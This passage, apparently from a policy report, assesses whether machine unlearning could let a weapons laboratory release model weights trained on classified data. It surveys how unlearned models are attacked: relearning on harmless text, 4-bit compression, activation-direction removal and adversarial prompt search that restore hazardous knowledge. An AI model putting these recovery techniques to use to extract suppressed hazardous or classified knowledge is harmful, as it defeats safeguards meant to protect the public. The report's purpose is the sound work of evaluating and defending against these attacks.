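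The WMDP experiments showed a milder form of this difficulty. CUT preserved general biology and computer science fairly well, but scores fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget sets. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

A better retain set could help, but it is not obvious what it should contain. Li and colleagues collected retain texts on ordinary biology and cybersecurity but switched to Wikipedia text, because training on texts close to the forget set tended to restore the unwanted knowledge. But work by Chang and colleagues suggests that retain texts with the same sentence structure as the forget set reduce the damage. Together these results suggest using laboratory reports that resemble the classified ones but cover unrelated subjects.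 Such a set might preserve the model's command of technical prose, but it would do little to preserve its knowledge of closely related physics.

### Suppression and removal

A model can stop giving an answer because the knowledge has been removed, or because it has been suppressed, meaning it is still in the model but doesn't reach the output. In *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by which of these their designers intended. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU and refusal training as suppression. They argue that the attempts at removal mostly end up suppressing knowledge too.

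In experiments summarized by Ren and colleagues, Hong and colleagues transferred activations and restored original weights in selected parts of unlearned models. They concluded that unlearning by fine-tuning mainly adjusts coefficients near the output and leaves the stored knowledge in place.

A second experiment in the review used TOFU's invented authors to compare a model's activations for authors it should forget, authors it should keep, and authors it had never encountered. All three sets came from the same source and had similar activations before unlearning. Afterward, the activations for the kept and unknown authors were still close together, but those for the authors to be forgotten formed a separate, distant group. If the model had lost its knowledge of these authors, their activations should have resembled those for the unknown authors. Better unlearning scores tended to go with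 a wider separation, which suggests that the model had learned to recognize the material it was meant to forget and react to it.

This matters for release even if the model never gives a classified answer. Someone with the weights could test which subjects set off the reaction. At a minimum, that might reveal what the laboratory had tried to remove, and the list of topics could itself be sensitive. Recognition of a topic would also explain why, as the review reports, unlearning on a random 5 per cent of a forget set can work about as well as unlearning on all of it. That result would be hard to explain if the methods deleted facts one by one.

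Li and colleagues, however, trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from an unlearned model's activations, layer by layer, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would elicit the answers also failed after 2,500 steps, whereas fewer than 50 had been enough for the original model. But the search covered just one question from each of two subjects. The classifiers read activations, which the unlearning method deliberately scrambles, so knowledge in the weights of later layers could have gone unused and undetected. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that their method does not stop someone who holds the weights from restoring the knowledge with further training.

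Ren and colleagues consider suppression good enough for many commercial products, where the developer controls how people use the model. A developer that releases the weights gives up that control. DOE's test also covers both whether matter contains classified information and whether it reveals it, and suppression at best addresses the second part.

Compressing an unlearned model may be enough to restore what it was meant to forget. Fan and colleagues tested this on MUSE, a benchmark that first fine-tunes a model on chosen texts, much as a laboratory would, and then tries to remove some of them. On the benchmark's collection of books, a model unlearned with NPO scored 2.1 on a test of the material it should have forgotten, where lower is better. When they stored its weights in 4 bits each, the score rose to 30.3 without any new training. The same compression barely changed the results on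 WMDP, where the knowledge came from the model's original training. People routinely compress models this way to run them on cheaper computers, so a reviewer would have to assume that some recipients would do it.

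## Relearning tests and claims of tamper resistance

People who receive a model's weights can train them further as well as compress them, and can return to the original file whenever an attempt fails. They have no time limit, so they can also wait for methods invented after the reviewers ran their tests.

A relearning attack is brief further training that brings back knowledge an unlearned model seemed to have lost. Reviewers of released weights would have to try it, because fine-tuning is cheap and many recipients will do it anyway, even if they aren't looking for secrets. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that unlearning should ideally survive small amounts of fine-tuning, questions in foreign languages, and deliberate attempts to extract the knowledge, but that unlearning methods often fail to do so.

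### Telling recovery from reteaching

Suppose a laboratory makes a model unlearn the failure temperature of valve 417, and a tester then trains the model on the sentence "The seal on valve 417 failed at 62 degrees." The model will answer "62", but so would a model that had never contained the figure, so the answer doesn't help the tester determine whether unlearning had removed it from the weights. Counting the training steps helps only if the tester knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

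Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They take a set of facts that nobody could infer from one another, make the model unlearn all of them, and divide them at random into two groups, T and V. They then retrain the model on T and ask it about V. If valve 417 is in V and the retraining covered only other valves, a correct answer cannot have come from the retraining, so the figure must still have been in the weights. Retraining on T can recover the figure because unlearning often suppresses a whole type of answer at once, and reversing that for some facts tends to reverse it for the rest.

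The test rests on a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives away about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different. A weights file that met this condition for every classified fact would have a good claim not to "contain" any of them in the sense of DOE's rule.

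Deeb and Roger applied the test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5 per cent. They retrained the models on 628 questions and tested them on another 157. For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

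That figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65 per cent on four-choice questions, 88 per cent of its score would be 57.2 per cent, which is about 80 per cent of the way from guessing (25 per cent) to the original score. Retraining would therefore still have recovered most of the knowledge that the methods were supposed to remove. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dates so aggressively that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back many of the dates, so even a badly damaged model can hold knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

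One of their results is much more encouraging for a weapons laboratory. They fine-tuned the model on random birthdays for invented people, then tried to remove that information. RMU failed again, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so these two methods had removed nearly everything that the test could detect.

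Fine-tuning a model on a laboratory's archive seems closer to the birthdays experiment than to the dates experiment. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one fine-tuned dataset. That dataset was a list of unconnected birthdays, whereas a weapons archive contains thousands of reports that repeat and refer to the same facts. Long training on such an archive may change the weights more deeply. The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with a large unclassified engineering archive.

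Failure to recover a fact in this test does not prove that the fact is gone. If the facts in a model were hidden separately, retraining on some might not restore the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a model like that. They fine-tuned only the first half of its layers on birthdays, until it was 98 per cent accurate, and then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, but retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The test therefore worked in a difficult but artificial case.

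Weapons facts would be hard to divide into T and V, because physics connects them. A model retrained on half of a set of measurements might work out the other half. To allow for this, the tester would have to apply the same retraining to a reference model trained without the classified data, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays.

### Retraining on harmless text

An attacker may not need any of the forgotten facts to reverse unlearning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which by definition excludes the hazardous material. Two had undergone unlearning. The third had only been trained to refuse hazardous questions, using a standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The original model answered 64.4 per cent of the WMDP biology questions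 correctly, and guessing would score 25 per cent. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Treatment | Score after treatment | Score after ten examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% |

Training on a thousand examples restored the full score in all three cases. Ten examples are too few to teach a model hundreds of facts about biology, and these ten did not contain those facts. NPO resisted relearning best, but it had already lowered the model's score on the general MMLU test by 6 points. RMU resisted relearning less than refusal training did, even though refusal training is not meant to remove any knowledge.

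Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found the same weakness when they trained unlearned models on public text about related subjects. Medical articles led one model to give harmful information about bioweapons, and general wiki articles about Harry Potter led another to reproduce memorized text word for word. The second result is clearer evidence that the knowledge had remained in the model, since general articles about a novel do not supply its exact wording. For a weapons model, the equivalent would be publicly available textbooks and journal papers on materials under pressure.

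More recent work suggests that the form of the text may matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that topical relevance plays only a limited part and attributed much of the effect to sentence structure. In its experiments, varying the rigid sentence patterns in the forget set before unlearning consistently suppressed this kind of relearning. This would be easy to do with a weapons archive. Without it, the archive would be vulnerable to relearning, because technical reports follow fixed templates and an adversary could retrain the model on the many unclassified reports that the laboratories publish in the same style.

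The laboratory itself might accidentally revive the secrets while repairing damage caused by their removal. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) studies how removing one subject from a model damages others whose internal representations overlap with it, even when the subjects seem unrelated. Its "superposition-aware" defence retrains the model to repair the damage, with an added training term meant to keep the removed items suppressed. The repair partly revived those items in 10 of 12 tests. In the worst case, removal had lowered a Llama model's score on them from 0.830 to 0.294, and the repair raised it to 0.585, reversing more than half of the drop. The paper does not claim that the defence resists tampering, and the attacker it considers can only submit removal requests, not change the weights.

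A laboratory that removed classified results on a metal from a model and then retrained it on public physics about that metal would take the same risk. It would have to test the final weights and repeat the tests after any later correction.

### Recovery without retraining

Some methods recover knowledge without any further training, which makes it even harder to argue that the knowledge came from outside. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the direction at each layer that separated them, and removed that direction while the model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7 per cent, slightly more than before unlearning. In a separate experiment, they deleted the 0.9 per cent of RMU's weights that seemed most responsible for the suppression, which raised the unlearned model's score to 54.0 per cent. NPO was more resistant to both methods, scoring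 45.1 and 40.4 per cent.

The first of these attacks used the model from before unlearning, which in the nuclear case would be classified and unavailable to an adversary, but the researchers also developed a version that does not need it. If the laboratory had started from a model with public weights, an adversary could also compare the released model with that starting point and see the combined effect of the classified training and the unlearning.

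Łucki and colleagues also revisited the automated prompt search that the WMDP team had tried on RMU without success. They changed what the search optimized and ran it on six questions. It found an opening text that raised the model's score on the whole biology set to 53.9 per cent. This success came about six months after the failed attempt. It is a reason for reviewers to give little weight to a list of failed attacks unless the people who ran them had studied the particular unlearning method and adapted the attacks to it.

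The multiple-choice scores may exaggerate what an attacker would gain in practice. With these opening texts, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers to the hazardous questions were often wrong and overconfident. An adversary who wanted one classified number would not know whether to believe the model's answer.

Other techniques for removing capabilities share RMU's weakness. Łucki and colleagues cite a comparison by Che and colleagues in which eight techniques, including RMU, were all susceptible to off-the-shelf attacks, though to varying degrees.

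Compression needs the least skill of all. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, 4-bit storage revived books that NPO had suppressed, probably because of rounding. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those values run from −0.075 to 0.075 in steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.0312 is stored as 0.035. If unlearning had moved this weight to 0.0335, it would still be stored as 0.035, so compression would undo the change. Unlearning usually makes small changes, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding removes small changes. A laboratory can easily check for this weakness by compressing the model to each common precision and repeating its tests.

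### Defences against retraining

Several groups have tried to build unlearned models that stay unlearned when someone retrains them. One of the best known methods, tampering attack resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, includes simulated attacks in the training. In outline, it looks for weights that make this sum small:

average over simulated attacks A of ℓ_f(A(θ)) + λ ℓ_r(θ)

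Here A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. As in ordinary unlearning, ℓ_f and ℓ_r are the two penalties, and λ sets the balance between them. The method penalizes what the model would reveal after an attack as well as what it reveals now. Simulating attacks during training takes extra computing, and the protection may not extend to attacks that differ from the simulated ones.

That limit has already shown up in practice. Łucki and colleagues say TAR can prevent some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's designers showed it was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights and is popular because it takes little compute. Deeb and Roger also tested a rival defence, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. They tried a wide range of training settings on a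 model that RepNoise's designers had supplied. After retraining, the defended and undefended models were equally accurate on the held-out questions. An adversary with a copy of the weights can run the same kind of search over training settings.

A more promising line of work starts from an explanation of why relearning is so fast. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how a model's activations vary across forget-set text. Most of the variation lies along a few "dominant" directions, which many passages share, and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of "minor" ones. Unlearning mainly changes the model along the dominant directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90 per cent of the change there. Their simplified theory gives the share of the change along direction k that an attacker reverses in T steps as

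1 − e^(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If cσ_k² is 0.1, then 50 steps reverse 99 per cent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, 50 steps reverse only 5 per cent.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before it calculates the unlearning penalty, so the changes fall mostly on the minor ones. Its developers combined it with existing techniques and ran Deeb and Roger's test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the output of part of each layer away from its original value. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) filters shared directions out of each update, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights that small changes affect less. The scores are the average probability, in per cent, that the model gave to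 the right answer. The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
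| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The methods in the last three rows are a real advance on RMU, and they lower the model's MMLU score by less than one point. Most of the gain comes from CIR, which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining only from 54.6 to 53.9. Xiao and colleagues write that adding MCU to CIR gives substantially lower scores after retraining than any other combination, but their appendix shows SAM doing better on cybersecurity. The differences between the best methods may not mean much, because the test sets had only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, a fifth of 203 and 144.

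The defence also withstood a stronger attack, in which the attacker had the original model and trained the unlearned one to imitate the original's activations. The cybersecurity score rose only from 25.8 to 28.7, while the score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 25.2 to 58.6. This is probably the best published sign that unlearning could one day withstand retraining.

Xiao and colleagues did not test MCU against adversarial prompts or compression, and they warn against treating robust unlearning as a complete safety guarantee. They also evaluated MCU only on multiple-choice questions, which Fan and colleagues found can overstate how well unlearning has worked.

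Their formula is also less reassuring for a permanent release than for a commercial one. The direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to restore, so 5,000 instead of 50. That might put off a casual user, but a government laboratory could easily run the extra steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that longer training would not help an attacker who lacked the original text, because the minor directions encode details specific to individual passages, and training on other passages pulls them inconsistently and never restores them. But the argument treats the network as approximately linear, and their longest attack on the WMDP questions was 100 passes over a small dataset.

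### Making recovery as costly as learning afresh

It may be unreasonable to require that no trace of the data remain in the weights. An adversary gains nothing from the release if recovering a fact from the weights takes as much effort as learning it without them. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require information to be hard enough to access, but add that people tend to overestimate how hard access is.

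This criterion is sensible for the material in WMDP. The underlying facts are in published papers, so an adversary can always collect the papers and train a model on them. That training might take some days and a modest amount of computing. An unlearning method that made recovery take as much time and computing would have done all that unlearning can do, and further effort would be more useful elsewhere.

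Restricted Data has no such affordable alternative. An adversary cannot download the training text and would have to steal the facts or repeat the research, which may have taken a national laboratory decades and sometimes required nuclear tests that are no longer politically possible. The cost-of-recovery criterion therefore still makes sense for weapons data, but the required cost is thousands of times higher. A defence that forced an attacker to spend a million dollars on computing would be a major success for a commercial developer, but weights released with that protection would still be by far the cheapest source of weapons data in the world.

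The lack of training text helps the defender somewhat, because many relearning experiments give the attacker some of the forgotten material, which most adversaries of a weapons laboratory would not have. But ten harmless examples were enough against RMU, and declassified documents offer material much closer to the subject. The most skilled adversaries may also have the best data for relearning. A state with nuclear weapons has its own classified measurements on many of the same materials and problems, and could use them as the group T in Deeb and Roger's test. Anything the retrained model then revealed about American results would be new to that state.

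A low average recovery rate is also less reassuring for classified data than for other dangerous knowledge. If retraining restores 5 per cent of a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, a developer may reasonably call the removal a success, because that 5 per cent is of little use to an attacker. For DOE, each recovered fact that is still classified would be a disclosure. If the model was trained on 10,000 classified facts, 5 per cent would be 500 disclosures, and a test of a few dozen questions could not show that the true figure was zero.

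Retraining can also recover part of a classified value without the model ever stating it. Suppose the value could be any of 16 equally likely numbers, and the retrained model's output narrows them to two. That output provides three of the four bits needed to identify the value, and an adversary with a laboratory could test both candidates. Whether or not the original weight file "reveals" the value under DOE's definition, it fails the mutual-information standard because the information was still in the weights.

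An estimate of the cost of recovery applies only to a particular date. Computing gets cheaper and attacks improve, as the prompt search against RMU did within months, but matter containing Restricted Data never becomes unclassified through age alone. Because a released file cannot be recalled, a reviewer who relied on cost would have to judge what recovery will cost in twenty or thirty years.

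## Retraining, rolling back and distilling without the classified data

A laboratory doesn't have to argue about what is hidden in a set of weights if it can show that no classified data went into them. That is the point of exact unlearning, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, defined precisely. Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the program reads the documents, so the same data can produce many different models. A method is exact if training on everything and then unlearning part of it gives the same probability distribution over models as never using that part:

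P(weights | train on D and d, then unlearn d) = P(weights | train on D)

where d is the data to remove and D is everything else.

Comparing two weights files therefore reveals very little about whether d was used in training, because two runs on the same data usually end with different weights, and runs on different data can end with the same ones. The evidence has to come from the training procedure. If the code is correct and d was not among its inputs, the weights cannot depend on d, and nobody needs to inspect them. Bourtoule and colleagues call retraining without the data a "certificate" for the data's owner. Better attacks have repeatedly defeated approximate unlearning, but they do not weaken this argument. It does depend on good records, since DOE would have to trust the list of training documents, the code and the people who ran it. A laboratory could make that easier by retraining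 on an unclassified computer that had never held Restricted Data.

Exact unlearning does not protect the earlier model. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds removed text by comparing the models from before and after the removal. When the second model came from exact retraining, the attack still rebuilt 5 per cent of the removed samples perfectly, compared with 51.25 per cent when the text was removed with NPO and the attacker had full access to the models. If a developer found a classified document in the training data of a published model and replaced the model with a clean one, anyone who had kept the old file could compare the two.

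### Going back to a checkpoint

The kind of exact unlearning that takes the least work is going back to an old copy of the model. If classified data entered only during fine-tuning, the checkpoint saved just before it was not trained on that data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the more general technique of restarting from a checkpoint never trained on the unwanted data, and says that it offers "verifiable guarantees". A checkpoint stored on a classified network would still need a review before it could leave, but if the laboratory had kept a duplicate outside the network, it could release that one instead.

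The checkpoint from before the classified training may not be worth declassifying. If the laboratory started from a commercial model, that checkpoint is the developer's own product, which was never classified and which the laboratory probably has no right to publish. If it started from a downloadable model, anyone can already download the checkpoint.

Declassifying a model is worthwhile only if the model adds something to what is already public. Exact unlearning removes every gain that came from the classified data, including harmless ones such as a better grasp of the laboratory's abbreviations or more reliable long calculations. The laboratory can keep whatever the model learned from unclassified material, including published reports, simulation outputs, research software, and corrections from scientists who used it. These gains could be large for a laboratory with decades of unclassified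 research.

How easily a laboratory can keep these gains depends on the order of training. If it trains on its unclassified material first and saves a checkpoint before adding the classified files, it can return to that checkpoint without retraining. If it mixes the two, every checkpoint after the first mixed batch depends on classified data, and the laboratory has to run the unclassified training again. With federated learning, as in the Chandler pilot, one laboratory's classified files would make the weights at all three laboratories depend on classified data.

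### Training in partitions

Bourtoule and colleagues wanted to make removal cheap even when the unwanted record could be anywhere in the data. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into S shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of updates. Each model receives its shard in R slices, and the program saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. In use, the models vote on the answer. To remove a record, an engineer finds its shard, goes back to the checkpoint before its slice, and retrains that one model from there. For a single removal, the greatest possible speed-up over full retraining is

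(R + 1) × S / 2

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, that is a factor of 510. The measured gains were far smaller, because several removals usually affect several shards. Retraining was 4.63 times faster for 8 removals from a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster for 18 removals from a set of house-number images, with less than 2 percentage points of accuracy lost. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from an already trained model reduced the accuracy loss to about 2 points.

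Those were image and data classifiers, whose predictions can be combined by voting on a label. With a group of language models, the laboratory would have to run all of them and combine their probabilities for every word. According to Ren and colleagues, using more shards reduces the computation needed for each removal but leaves more models to train and maintain. The laboratory also has to choose this design before training starts. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls sharding impractical for a model already trained in the ordinary way.

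Unlike the companies SISA was meant for, a weapons laboratory knows in advance what it will have to remove. It could put all its classified files in one shard and later delete that shard's model without any retraining. But this is hardly different from keeping separate classified and unclassified models. Partitioning would be more useful if DOE declassified information one topic at a time. The laboratory could train a separate model for each topic and submit each one for review when DOE declassified its topic. This would work only if every report belonged clearly to one topic, and many weapons reports surely do not.

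### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to get a similar separation inside one model. Engineers reserve some of the weights for the unwanted subject, direct what the model learns about it into those weights during training, and set them to zero afterward. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with selective gradient masking. Their method treats three kinds of training text differently:

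| Text | Weights active while the model reads it | Weights that it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | all | reserved only |
| Labelled as wanted | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

The last row gives the reason for using masking. If a filter misses an unwanted document, the model learns from it in full. With masking, the reserved weights already handle the subject, so a missed document mostly updates those weights, and deleting them removes most of its effect.

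Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge remains after an attempt to remove it. They trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled, and tried to remove what the models had learned of Spanish. One model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved weights were removed, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 0.7 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent even when 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell as models grew.

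They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 350 steps of further training to restore the lost performance, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, but only 50 steps when RMU had been used. The method took about 5 or 6 per cent more computing. These models are tiny by current standards, and the team scored them on how well they predicted text, not on whether they knew particular facts.

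This would appeal to a weapons laboratory because one training run would produce a full model for cleared staff and a stripped one for everyone else. But the stripped model does not qualify as exact unlearning. In the Spanish experiment, both languages updated the embeddings (the weights that turn tokens into numbers), which stayed in the model. The unwanted data also has an indirect effect, because the reserved weights are active when the model reads unlabelled text and so affect how that text changes all the other weights. The weights left after the removal have therefore been adjusted slightly in response to weights that the unwanted data had set.

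A laboratory could close both routes by letting only unclassified text update the embeddings and by labelling every document, so that none fell under the last row of the table. The surviving weights should then, in principle, be independent of the classified data. But the laboratory would lose the protection against labelling mistakes, which was the method's main advantage over leaving the classified files out.

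### Filtering before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a model trained without certain data lacks the knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep biological-weapons knowledge out of some of them. A program first flagged every document that contained enough terms from a set list. About 91 per cent of documents were not flagged and stayed in the training data. In the two-stage version, a small language model then read the flagged documents and decided which to discard, which took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total.

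The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted further training on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. This was more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text, the kind of harmless training that revives knowledge removed by unlearning, did not change the filtered models' scores.

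Ten thousand steps is a small number in absolute terms, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good text to train on. That obstacle is nearly decisive for Restricted Data, because a model that never received a secret can learn it only from someone who already has it. The attack would therefore disclose nothing new.

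The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. A second defence, circuit breaking, prevented this by scrambling the model's internal processing of harmful text. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This is a lesser concern for DOE because the weights don't reveal a passage that the user types in, though the model could still help an adversary understand a stolen fragment.

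Developers of leading commercial models also filter their training data, but it is hard to say how thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is the most informative recent work with a link to such a company, as one of its authors, Rathi, works at Anthropic and Stanford. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

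Rathi and Radford tested two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces them. A laboratory that used loss masking on the classified paragraphs of its reports would not achieve exact unlearning, because the updates for the surrounding words would depend on the secret ones. Removal was also much harder to reverse. Restoring the lost performance took 13 times as many tokens after removal as after RMU, and 3 times as many after loss masking.

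Rathi and Radford found that when a filter's error rate was low, even a slight increase made filtering noticeably less effective. Their best filter still disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. They note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents, and warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses.

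A weapons laboratory has an easier task in one respect, because it can leave out its classified archive without using a filter. The risk is that someone has misfiled classified facts among the unclassified documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98 per cent of the relevant documents. A filter that good would miss 10 out of 500 misfiled reports.

### Distilling an unlearned model

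Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to make unlearning harder to reverse. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then trained a student with random starting weights to minimize

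sum over possible next tokens of p_T × ln(p_T / p_S)

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each token. The student copies what the teacher does. Knowledge that the teacher still holds but no longer shows should be left behind.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why the random start matters. The team trained two models to imitate a third that had never been trained on the unwanted material. One began with random weights, and the other had previously learned the material. Both came to match the third model almost perfectly, but under further training the one that had previously learned the material regained it much faster than the one that had started from random weights learned it.

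Distilling into a new model costs nearly as much as training one, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ(student, at the start) = (1 − α) θ(teacher) + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the teacher's weights to erase. With the strongest settings, this method matched the resistance to relearning of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. In those tests, the researchers removed either Korean or multiplication and division from small models. On the WMDP questions, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and α at 0.25, distillation also slowed relearning, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88 per cent. The researchers suspect the score fell because they were able to distil on only a tiny amount of text, 0.015 per cent of the model's original training data.

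Distillation may be the most effective way to strengthen an unlearned model, but it cannot supply an argument from process. With α at 0.25, the student starts from three-quarters of the value of every weight in a classified file. Even a student with a random start learns everything from a teacher that has seen Restricted Data. If Y is a classified fact and the student's other inputs carry no information about it, the most that information theory guarantees is

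I(student; Y) ≤ I(teacher; Y)

so the student holds no more about the fact than the teacher did. Nothing here makes the quantity zero. If the teacher still leans slightly toward "62" when it reads about valve 417, the student will learn to lean the same way. Lee and colleagues showed that distillation can leave behind a whole language, which is quite different from showing that it leaves behind every individual number. A reviewer would be back to testing. The laboratory could avoid this by distilling from a teacher that had never seen classified data, but then it would have no need to unlearn anything.

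### How classified influence gets into a clean run

A laboratory can leave every classified document out of a retraining run and still let classified information affect the result.

Classified information could still influence the new model through the filter. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to draw up their list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject they wanted to exclude. If a weapons laboratory did the same with classified reports, the list would probably be classified itself, and it would determine which public documents were left out of the new model's training data. No secret would enter the weights directly, but the gaps in the model's knowledge, like an unlearned model's reaction to forgotten topics, could hint at what the laboratory wanted to hide. Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier could reliably identify tokens from the missing subject using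 a filtered model's activations. It would be safer to draw up the list from unclassified sources and cut whole subjects, so that the gaps do not closely match what is secret.

Synthetic text is a more serious problem. Developers often have one model write training material for another, and a laboratory might be tempted to use its classified model for this because it writes the best technical prose. This would be a form of distillation, and cleared staff who read the text could miss small regularities in its numbers. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents that another model had rewritten to be wrong about biological threats, and the filtered models' test scores often went up unexpectedly. They suspect that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses in the test rather than learned facts. Even so, the result shows how hard it is to predict what generated text will teach a model.

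Using classified tests to choose settings can also reveal a little about the classified data. If engineers train k versions and keep the one that scores best on a classified test, their choice can convey at most log₂ k bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 versions therefore conveys at most about 10 bits about the whole archive, less than a four-digit number does. The laboratory can avoid this by choosing settings on unclassified tests.

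These are all failures of record-keeping more than of mathematics, and a reviewer with a full history of the training run could find them. A history that lists only the training documents would show none of them. It also would not settle whether a clean model could work out Restricted Data from public sources, which is a separate problem.

### What retraining would cost

The models of O'Brien and colleagues are a convenient basis for an estimate. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one of their models took

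6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 550 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

The table covers a case in which classified data entered training at some point and the laboratory must now produce a model without it. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion chosen for quality and subject. Assuming an Nvidia H100 processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that training would take about 15,800 processor-hours, or just over eight days on 80 processors. The partition rows use the 20 shards and 50 slices from Bourtoule and colleagues, who found that training time grows in proportion to the amount of data.

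| Method | Tokens to process again | Processor-hours | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 550 billion | 15,800 | 100% |
| Rollback, repeating the last phase | 50 billion | 1,440 | 9% |
| Partition, classified data in the first slice of one shard | 27.5 billion | 790 | 5% |
| Partition, classified data in the last slice of one shard | 1.1 billion | 31 | 0.2% |
| Rollback, nothing to repeat | 0 | 0 | 0% |

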